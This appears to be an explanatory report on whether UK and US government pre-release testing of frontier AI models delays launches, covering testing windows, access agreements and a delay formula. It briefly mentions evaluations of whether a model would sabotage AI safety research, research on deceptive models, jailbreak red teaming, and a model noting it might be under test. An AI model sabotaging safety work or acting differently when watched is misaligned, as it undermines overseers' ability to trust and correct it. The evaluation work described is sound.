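# Whether government testing before release has delayed frontier AI models

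## What is government testing of AI models before release?

Pre-deployment testing by a government means that a state body examines a new AI model before the public can use it. The practice began in 2023. Britain does this testing through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in London, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Their staff look for abilities that people could misuse to do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Critics say the practice slows American and British developers relative to their rivals. Whether it does depends partly on when the tests take place during a model's development and what the testers can do about their findings.

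### From a trained model to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, code and other data. This gives the model most of its knowledge, but it is not yet a product. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, work through long problems, use tools and refuse certain requests. This stage usually produces several versions, and an outside tester may see a different version from the one customers get.

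The developer runs its own safety tests at the same time. Staff measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, and the results help them decide how strong its safeguards must be. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. Staff then try to get past these safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

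Outside testers, who may come from private firms, universities or governments, tend to start work around this point, and developers can use their findings to change the product. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British testers' first year, gives the example of a developer that strengthens its safeguards after learning which attacks got through. A late finding like this creates more work for the developer, which is the most obvious way a test could delay a launch.

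Some models then go into a limited preview, in which a small chosen group gets early access. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the company decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. General release, the date on which ordinary customers can use a model, comes last, though testing often continues afterwards.

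In practice, these steps overlap, and developers release many models without a preview. A government test that runs while the developer is still tuning filters or preparing servers may not delay the release.

### Britain's institute

In June 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the UK government's new AI safety team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. He says in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher at the time. In November 2023, the government launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

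The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Ministers wanted a public tester mainly because most testing of advanced models happened inside the companies that made them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. The other main reason was that some national security questions require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the first task of building the means to test the next year's models before they launched, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework".

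By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model before deployment. Hogarth's report does not name the model.

The institute took its present name on February 14, 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, explained the change in a statement ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the new name better reflected the team's work, which had always been to study serious risks with security implications, not to rule on free speech or bias. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This includes foreign models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The institute remains part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works with the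 National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's scientists.

### The American institute and its three names

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, also at the Bletchley summit (NIST, 2023). The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that same week. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help the department carry out its duties under the order by developing standards for testing models and giving researchers places to test them.

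The second Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and emphasis. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. Testing remained part of the institute's work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to study adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The administration did not design CAISI to slow American companies, whatever effect it has had on release dates.

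The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), appeared in the autumn of 2026. It presumably resulted from President Trump's order at the end of September that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12. An Associated Press story of November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also used it and noted that the centre had been CAISI "until recently". Most of the record on testing predates the change and uses the name CAISI.

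The centre is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Outsiders now have less evidence about its tests, even though the government's role in releases has grown.

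It has also become less clear who directs the centre. It formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, relaying a report by the news site The Information, wrote that three senior officials were to move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. When these arrangements began to change, Congress had not passed a law establishing the centre. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to do so, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

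### How the testers get access

Both institutes depend on developers for access to models. The first general undertaking came on the last day of the Bletchley summit, in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government published as chair. Ten countries and the European Union took part, with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society.

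The testing statement contains no deadline, no minimum period of access and no penalty for a company that declines. British ministers gave a firmer account, telling the UK Parliament that companies at the summit had promised to let the institute test their frontier models before deployment. China signed the summit's broader declaration on AI safety, but neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company appears in the testing statement. From the start, the developers who had promised to open their models to governments were American and European.

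On August 29, 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each, the institute would receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two governments had agreed that April to coordinate their testing, so both institutes could examine the same model.

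CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta and Amazon, which took part at Bletchley, are in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement.

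By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover assessment after deployment and other research as well as testing before release, and NIST did not break down the total by type, so 40 is not a count of launches that had to pass a government test. A model can also be unreleased without anyone having stopped it, because developers routinely have models that they are still preparing or that they built only for internal use.

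### What the testers receive and what they look for

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the ordinary version would often be useless for testing what the model can do. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the tester learns little about what information it could provide. The tester needs to find this out because somebody may later find a jailbreak or steal the model. To test the safeguards themselves, the tester needs a version with them switched on.

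The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, where government testers can check a model's answers against secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations that the developer's own staff may lack. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes.

Cyber, biological and chemical risks are the common core of the two institutes' work. UK AISI also tests safeguards, and in its first year it looked at whether models could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and at effects on society such as manipulation. In *Early lessons* the AI Security Institute describes four main methods:

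- Automated question sets, on which another AI model grades the answers against a rubric that experts have written.
- Agent tests, in which the model gets software tools and a task with many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, it must find an item hidden in a target computer system.
- Red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and probe for harmful abilities or for holes in its safeguards.
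- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

The automated tests are quick and broad, but they don't closely imitate how people use a model, and the institute cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. It therefore planned to test in tiers. A worrying result in the automated tests would lead to manual work, and a large jump in capability would lead to full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The time needed grows from a few days for the first tier to several weeks for the last. The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards, and the description dates from its first year, so present practice may differ.

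Ball and Frazier report, for example, that UK AISI found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. Governments can use a result like this to estimate how much stronger attackers might become. Whether the developer should release the model also depends on the safeguards, who would get access and how quickly defenders could prepare.

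### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute has had the legal power to block a release. The UK government deliberately withheld this power, writing in its institute's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In their first year, the testers also thought the science was too young for a test to certify that a model was safe.

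CAISI's position is similar, since its June 2025 mandate rests on voluntary agreements. Ball, a think-tank fellow, and Frazier, the head of a university programme on AI law, asked whether the president could compel developers to submit their models. The most likely basis they found was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president give priority to defence contracts, fund the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. Biden relied on the act to require testing in his 2023 executive order, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025. They thought forced disclosure of a model did not fit neatly into any of the act's powers. Their reading was preliminary, both supported voluntary testing, and no court had ruled on the question. Four weeks later Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that led to a federal review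 window for models with strong cyber capabilities.

The institutes cannot veto a release, so they can affect a launch date only if others act on their findings. A developer may choose to fix a weakness that the testers found, or other government officials may act on a finding and press the company to wait.

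## What does the charge of delay claim, and what would prove it?

Critics have warned since at least March 2024 that government oversight could slow American AI. Most worried about what the rules might become. Those who say the government has already delayed models point to events in June 2026 and blame White House decisions rather than routine testing by UK AISI or CAISI. The two complaints need different evidence, because a fear about the future can be reasonable even if no model has yet been delayed.

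### Critics who fear delay

The early warnings were about President Biden's 2023 executive order. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". He feared that America would trap its developers "in a regulatory cage" while China tried to catch up. He did not say that any launch had been delayed, and the American institute had not yet signed its first testing agreements when he testified.

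Senator Ted Cruz made a broader argument that summer in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said sweeping AI rules would protect large companies from competition and drive "real innovation across the Pacific to China", but he didn't mention testing before release. He came closer in a letter to the attorney general in late 2024, which the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes. He complained that the United States had agreed with Britain to align how the two countries evaluate models, and wrote that tying American policy to foreign agendas would "set the U.S. behind China", but he didn't name a delayed model.

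More warnings came in May 2026, after White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as drug companies do with new drugs. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replied that developers often build models in months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Out of Control's newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cited propranolol, a heart drug that American regulators approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay argued that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the economy. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, also expected mandatory vetting to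 harm innovation and competition.

These comparisons are with compulsory approval, so they are not a case against the voluntary testing that existed when they were made. Castro wanted Congress to give CAISI more money, and he wrote that the major developers had generally not objected to government access for testing. Out of Control's essay also accepted voluntary testing, as did the James Madison Institute, another opponent of mandatory review.

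Other critics doubted that testing would stay voluntary. Later in May, President Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary review about three hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had called him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American development. Another source gave Frazier and Rozenshtein a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", so his decision is weak evidence about the effects of testing. Trump signed a revised order on June 2, but Stout raised the same concern about it in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, cautioning that voluntary systems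 can harden over time, especially when their standards are classified or opaque.

### Critics who say it has happened

By late June some critics were describing delay as a fact. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball argued that the June order had in practice become a system of compulsory approval. Seven weeks earlier, he and Kevin Frazier had proposed a voluntary testing period. His evidence was that the administration had ended public access to Anthropic's Fable and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

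Londoño (2026) made much the same case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote that the government's standards were obscure and that companies that declined the supposedly voluntary tests would probably face retaliation. He also disliked formal licensing, but thought it would at least give companies published reasons and a way to appeal.

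Both men name specific models, which makes their charge much easier to check than a general warning. It is also narrower, since neither cites the events of June as evidence that the institutes' earlier tests had delayed anything.

### Four premises

To show that government testing set back a developer, a critic has to establish four things:

1. Testing lay on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible launch date.
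2. General release came later than it would have without the government.
3. The government caused the later date. The developer's own checks, a shortage of computing power or a commercial decision would not have produced it anyway.
4. The difference was large enough to matter against rivals.

When testing is voluntary, whether it is on the critical path depends partly on what the developer believes. A company that feels free to launch before the testers finish loses no time, however long they take. If it expects punishment for launching early, as Londoño thinks it should, it will wait, and the test is then on the critical path whatever the agreement says.

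The cause of a delay is usually harder to establish. Suppose government testers find a jailbreak and the developer spends a week fixing it. If the company's own staff would have found the same weakness a day later, the government caused little of the delay. If only testers with secret knowledge of weapons could have found it, the government caused the whole delay, though the public also got a safer model. Companies also hold models back for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

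### Calculating the delay

Suppose a model is ready for outside testers, but the developer still has *P* days of its own work to do before launch, such as safety tests and preparing servers. Government testing starts after *s* days, lasts *w* days and leads to *f* days of repairs. If the developer waits for the testers and then makes the repairs:

**Delay = max(0, s + w + f − P)**

"Max" means the larger of the two values, so the delay is zero whenever the government's part finishes first. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

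| Case | P | s | w | f | Testing and repairs end | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-day test | 25 | 2 | 10 | 1 | Day 13 | 0 days |
| 30-day test | 25 | 2 | 30 | 1 | Day 33 | 8 days |
| 10-day test, serious finding | 25 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Day 32 | 7 days |
| 10-day test, late start | 25 | 20 | 10 | 1 | Day 31 | 6 days |
| 10-day test, little other work left | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | Day 13 | 3 days |

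In the first case, the developer still has 12 days of other work after the testing and repairs are done, so the test doesn't delay the launch. With the same start date and repairs, the test could last 22 days without delaying the launch. Each additional day of testing would delay it by a day.

A short test can still delay a release if it starts late or finds something serious. A small agency runs a real risk of starting late. Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI had the staff to test all the models that might arrive at once, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If CAISI could test only one model at a time and took 30 days for each, testing those six would take six months, and the later ones would have to wait.

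The formula assumes that engineers can't make the repairs while they finish their other work, and *f* should include only repairs that the company would not have made anyway. It also assumes that the test has an end. If officials ask a company to wait until they are satisfied, *w* has no fixed limit, which is close to Ball and Londoño's complaint. A preview for selected users, which the formula leaves out, may add more time. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that under the June order the government's review comes before access for trusted partners, so ordinary customers may wait longer than the review lasts.

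### How much would a delay matter?

Ball makes the strongest case that even a short delay is expensive. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay", he writes, cuts into that period.

If the profitable period lasts three months, the 8-day delay in the table would use up about 9% of it. According to Out of Control's essay, models often last 10 to 15 months, and the same delay would be 2% or 3% of that. Neither percentage is an estimate of lost revenue. A developer loses those days for good only if its rivals' next models arrive on schedule. If its American rivals have to wait for the same tests, their models will be late too. Chinese rivals don't face the American tests, but according to the Carnegie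 Endowment (2026), China's own vetting before release is far more burdensome than anything in Trump's order.

A delay may also harm people other than AI developers, even if it has no effect on competition between developers. In the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), Ed Tarnowski argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer when they have to wait for the best tools for finding software flaws. The size of the harm would depend on whether those organisations got early access and whether attackers already had similar tools.

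### Launches planned around a test

A search for postponed launches can miss delays that developers have built into their plans. Ball and Frazier suggested in May 2026 that companies might agree to testing two or three weeks before general release. A developer that expected this could include those weeks in its schedule, announce a date and meet it. Outsiders would see no postponement, even though the model might have come out sooner without the test.

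Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order that Trump refused to sign in May, but they acknowledged that with the draft's 90-day window, "a lab that participates ships later than one that doesn't". This is plausible for 90 days, but a 10-day window need not delay release, because the developer may have more than 10 days of its own work left.

The objection is right that the announced date may already include the wait, so delay should be measured from the date the model would have come out without government involvement. But even a planned test can't add more than *s + w + f* in the formula. For the 10-day test in the first row of the table, that is 13 days, and the delay would reach 13 days only if the developer had no work of its own left to do. Evidence that testers had a model for only a few days would therefore rule out a long built-in delay, unless testing started late or the repairs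 took a long time.

Fear of the government could delay a model by more than the time its tests take. A developer that can't predict what officials will do may leave extra time in its schedule or hold the model back, and the length of the tests would not show this delay. After the government restricted Fable, Thierer and Chilson predicted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) that unexplained export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". They were writing about export controls rather than testing, and they gave no example of a company that had done this.

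Researchers could look for built-in delay by comparing how long a developer took to launch finished models before and after it began sharing them with governments, but the developer may have expanded its own safety checks over the same period. They could also compare its tested and untested models, but governments are likely to choose the most capable models, which may need more work anyway. Two internal schedules for the same model, one with the government test and one without, would be much better evidence.

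### Costs other than delay

A test that doesn't delay the launch still takes staff time. The developer's engineers have to prepare a version without the usual safeguards, give the testers secure access to it and go through the results with them. Castro includes compliance costs among the harms of mandatory approval but gives no figures. Out of Control's essay argues that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams, while start-ups and university labs can't. The essay is about mandatory approval, but even a voluntary test could take a larger share of a small company's staff time.

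Helping the testers can delay the next model if it takes engineers away from building it. A calculation of the delay to the current launch won't include this. Sharing an unreleased model also carries a security risk. Ball and Frazier warned that companies might stop cooperating if they thought sharing models would lead to leaks.

Testing may also benefit developers commercially. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use new models if they are unsure of the risks, so a tested model could come out a little later and still win customers faster. They offer this as a possibility and give no sales figures to support it.

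### Why the evidence is thin

Developers rarely publish their internal launch schedules, so a company can move a planned release by two weeks without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can see when a model came out, but usually not when the company first meant to release it or how much work remained when testing began.

The US government has also become more secretive about its tests. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, the results of testing under the June order will be classified. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for this testing in early August but declined to publish it.

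CAISI stopped publishing its own reports in the same month as the order. On June 9, 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, says the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The centre was expected to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The centre had still not resumed publishing by November, according to ABC News.

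Publishing a report on the tests could show whether the testers found anything serious enough to justify waiting. It would not settle whether testing delayed the release, because a report on what a model can do need not include the developer's planned launch date.

Developers' statements are useful evidence, but developers have reasons to slant them. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026, which would be odd if the company thought the centre's tests were badly slowing it down. But Cruz's argument suggests another explanation, that large developers welcome oversight because it burdens smaller competitors more. Silence is also hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Anthropic's open disagreement with the government's restriction of Fable, so at least one developer has been willing to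 object in public. But a company quietly asked to wait a week might prefer not to mention it.

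## How long do government testers get before a release?

Government testers seem to get about a week or less with a new model before it comes out. Where its length is known, their access ranged from three working days to eight days. All of these cases involve models that Anthropic released between September 2025 and February 2026, so they may not be typical of other developers.

### Documented windows

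The best evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In a summary for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, UK AISI says it got access on September 22, 2025. The model came out on September 29, so the institute had seven days at most. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the window as less than a week in one passage and one week in another. Anthropic acknowledged that the institute had sent its initial findings "on fairly short notice".

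Anthropic published both the start date and the length of UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.5. The testing began on November 13, 2025 and lasted eight days. Anthropic released the model on November 24, three or four days after the testing ended.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, gives these release dates and quotes several more testing windows from system cards. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it is weaker evidence than the system cards. Its entries for UK AISI's tests of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 match the cards.

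Other sources mention a test without giving its length. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes had "a limited period" with that model in 2024. UK AISI lists a joint test of OpenAI's o1 from later that year. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes several successive versions of its jailbreak defences. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions UK AISI's access to Mythos Preview, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* covers the two most recent models in the table.

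"Unknown" means the source in the last column doesn't give the information. A snapshot is a copy of the model from some point during training.

| Model | Government tester | Length of access | Version tested | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | UK AISI and CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | NIST |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | UK AISI and CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | AISI |
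| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | Unknown; repeated access | Several versions of the safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Pre-release snapshot | Anthropic, system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Early snapshot | Anthropic, system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | Unknown | miclchen |
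| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Unknown | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Unknown | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | TNW |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before launch | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | ITPro |

The five known testing windows are a small sample. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some of those took place after release, but there must have been many more pre-release tests than the table shows.

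UK AISI's testing of Opus 4.5 could have delayed the release by at most 11 days, even if Anthropic had no other work left, because the model came out 11 days after the testing began.

Mythos 5.1 is the only case in the table with a testing window of zero. Anthropic launched it on September 1, 2026 for approved partners only. According to ITPro, which relays a Financial Times story, the company did not give UK AISI access before launch, the first time it had left the institute out, but did give access to similar American organisations. TNW reports that Anthropic hadn't explained why. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

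A tester without access to a model can't delay its launch. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that such a tester also can't help fix the model before release. UK AISI may still find problems in Mythos 5.1 later, but partners will already be using it.

### How long private testers get

Private organisations also test models before release, and more of their testing windows are public. METR, a research group, measures how well models complete long tasks by themselves, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Neither is a government body, so their windows can't fill the gaps in the table above. All the figures below come from miclchen.

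| Model | Private tester | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
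| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times at OpenAI were shrinking. The company began recruiting outside experts to examine GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Outside testers started on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release, though how long each had access is unclear. METR, another outside tester, had a week to test GPT-4.5.

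METR then got more time to test. It received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, six days before the launch. Charnock and colleagues also noticed an improvement in some recent tests, but wrote that outside testers still generally got days rather than weeks. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, but it ran a different and narrower test than METR, so this doesn't show that testing periods have become shorter again.

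The known government testing periods are all from Anthropic, and most of the private ones are from OpenAI. The longer private periods may therefore reflect a difference between the two companies, so they don't show that developers give governments less time than they give private testers.

### What testers can't do in three weeks

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published tests and standards to classify how much access outside testers get. Their scale for time runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They found no public evidence that any frontier developer had given outside testers more than 20 business days, except possibly those who tested GPT-4o.

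The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least that long is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Every government testing window of known length in the table is much shorter.

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and look for obvious weaknesses, which gives them a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new tests or adapt old ones, which they may need to do if a model has abilities that its predecessors lacked. They also can't build much custom software to let the model use tools and work through a long task. If they have to rely on a poor general-purpose version, the model may look weaker than it is.

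Three weeks or less also leaves little time to repeat runs, which testers need to do because a model can fail a task once and succeed the next time. If a model can break into a certain computer system in 20% of its attempts, a single run will miss this ability 80% of the time, but ten independent runs will miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Repeating runs also protects developers from false alarms, because testers can check whether a worrying result was a fluke or a fault in the test.

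Apollo Research, a private nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to save testing time by preparing in advance. In 2024 it described writing and reviewing its tests, and even drafting its reports, before a model arrived. Testing can then start immediately, but staff still have to adjust their prompts and tools to the new model, and they can't prepare tests for abilities they don't expect.

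Even with this preparation, the institute allowed a few days to run its lightest tests, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If that schedule still applied in early 2026, three working days with Opus 4.6 was enough to run the lightest tests but not to check and report the results.

UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5, which also limited how much it could examine. The institute focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In its summary for Anthropic, it cautioned that it had tried a limited set of scenarios and had not looked at other ways the model might cause harm.

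### What longer windows cost

Charnock and colleagues favour more access, but they concede that the main disadvantages of longer testing windows are possible release delays and the extra staff time developers need to oversee the testing. They do not estimate how long the delays would be.

In the previous section's invented example, a 10-day test caused no delay, but a test of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, would make the launch about six days late.

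Testing for longer also makes it more likely that the model will change in the meantime. If testers need 20 business days and the developer doesn't want to wait, the testers have to start on an earlier version. Charnock and colleagues warn that this version may differ too much from the one customers get. Short windows don't avoid the problem entirely, because tests before release typically use versions still in development, according to Hurel and colleagues.

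The difference between the tested version and the released one can be small. Anthropic compared the final Opus 4.5 with the earlier version that UK AISI had tested. The final model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected that UK AISI would have reached the same conclusion about the final model. This was Anthropic's own judgment, and UK AISI's summary covers only the earlier version.

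Anthropic also runs its own slower tests on earlier versions of its models. For Opus 4.5, these were biological red teaming and human uplift studies, which it ran on a version without safety training. It then compared that version with the released model on automated tests and concluded that the two performed equally well.

A government tester could similarly spend weeks testing an early version in detail, then a few days running automated checks on the final one. Most of the testing would then not delay the release. UK AISI was considering a version of this idea in 2024, but wrote that it was still unclear how similar the two models had to be. The method could also miss an ability that appears late in training if the automated checks don't cover it.

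Testers can also start early through repeated access. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its jailbreak defences and kept providing newer ones. A single number of days doesn't describe this arrangement very well, because the company could fix weaknesses during testing.

### More capable models cost more to test

Longer tests are becoming more useful because newer models can keep making progress on a task for longer. Testers usually limit how many steps a model can take, how long it can run or how much it can spend. UK AISI explained in March 2026 that these limits keep tests affordable and comparable. The limits mattered little with older models, because many of them soon got stuck no matter how much more they could spend.

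AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported broader results in July 2026. The institute's researchers gave models different computing budgets, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

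Longer tasks generally needed larger token budgets. A task a person could do in a minute took a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work took billions. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

A low token limit can therefore make a model look much less capable than it is. The institute estimated the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

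On a set of health questions, however, computing power beyond the usual budget made no difference. The evidence linking budgets to human working time comes only from cyber and software tasks, where a model can often check its own work and correct mistakes.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The warning is about money and computing power, and the institute did not say how many more days it needs. Separate attempts at a task can run at the same time, so a tester with enough money and access can finish many in a short window. A single long attempt is harder to speed up. If it takes two days, a tester with three working days can run it once but has no time to start again after a software fault.

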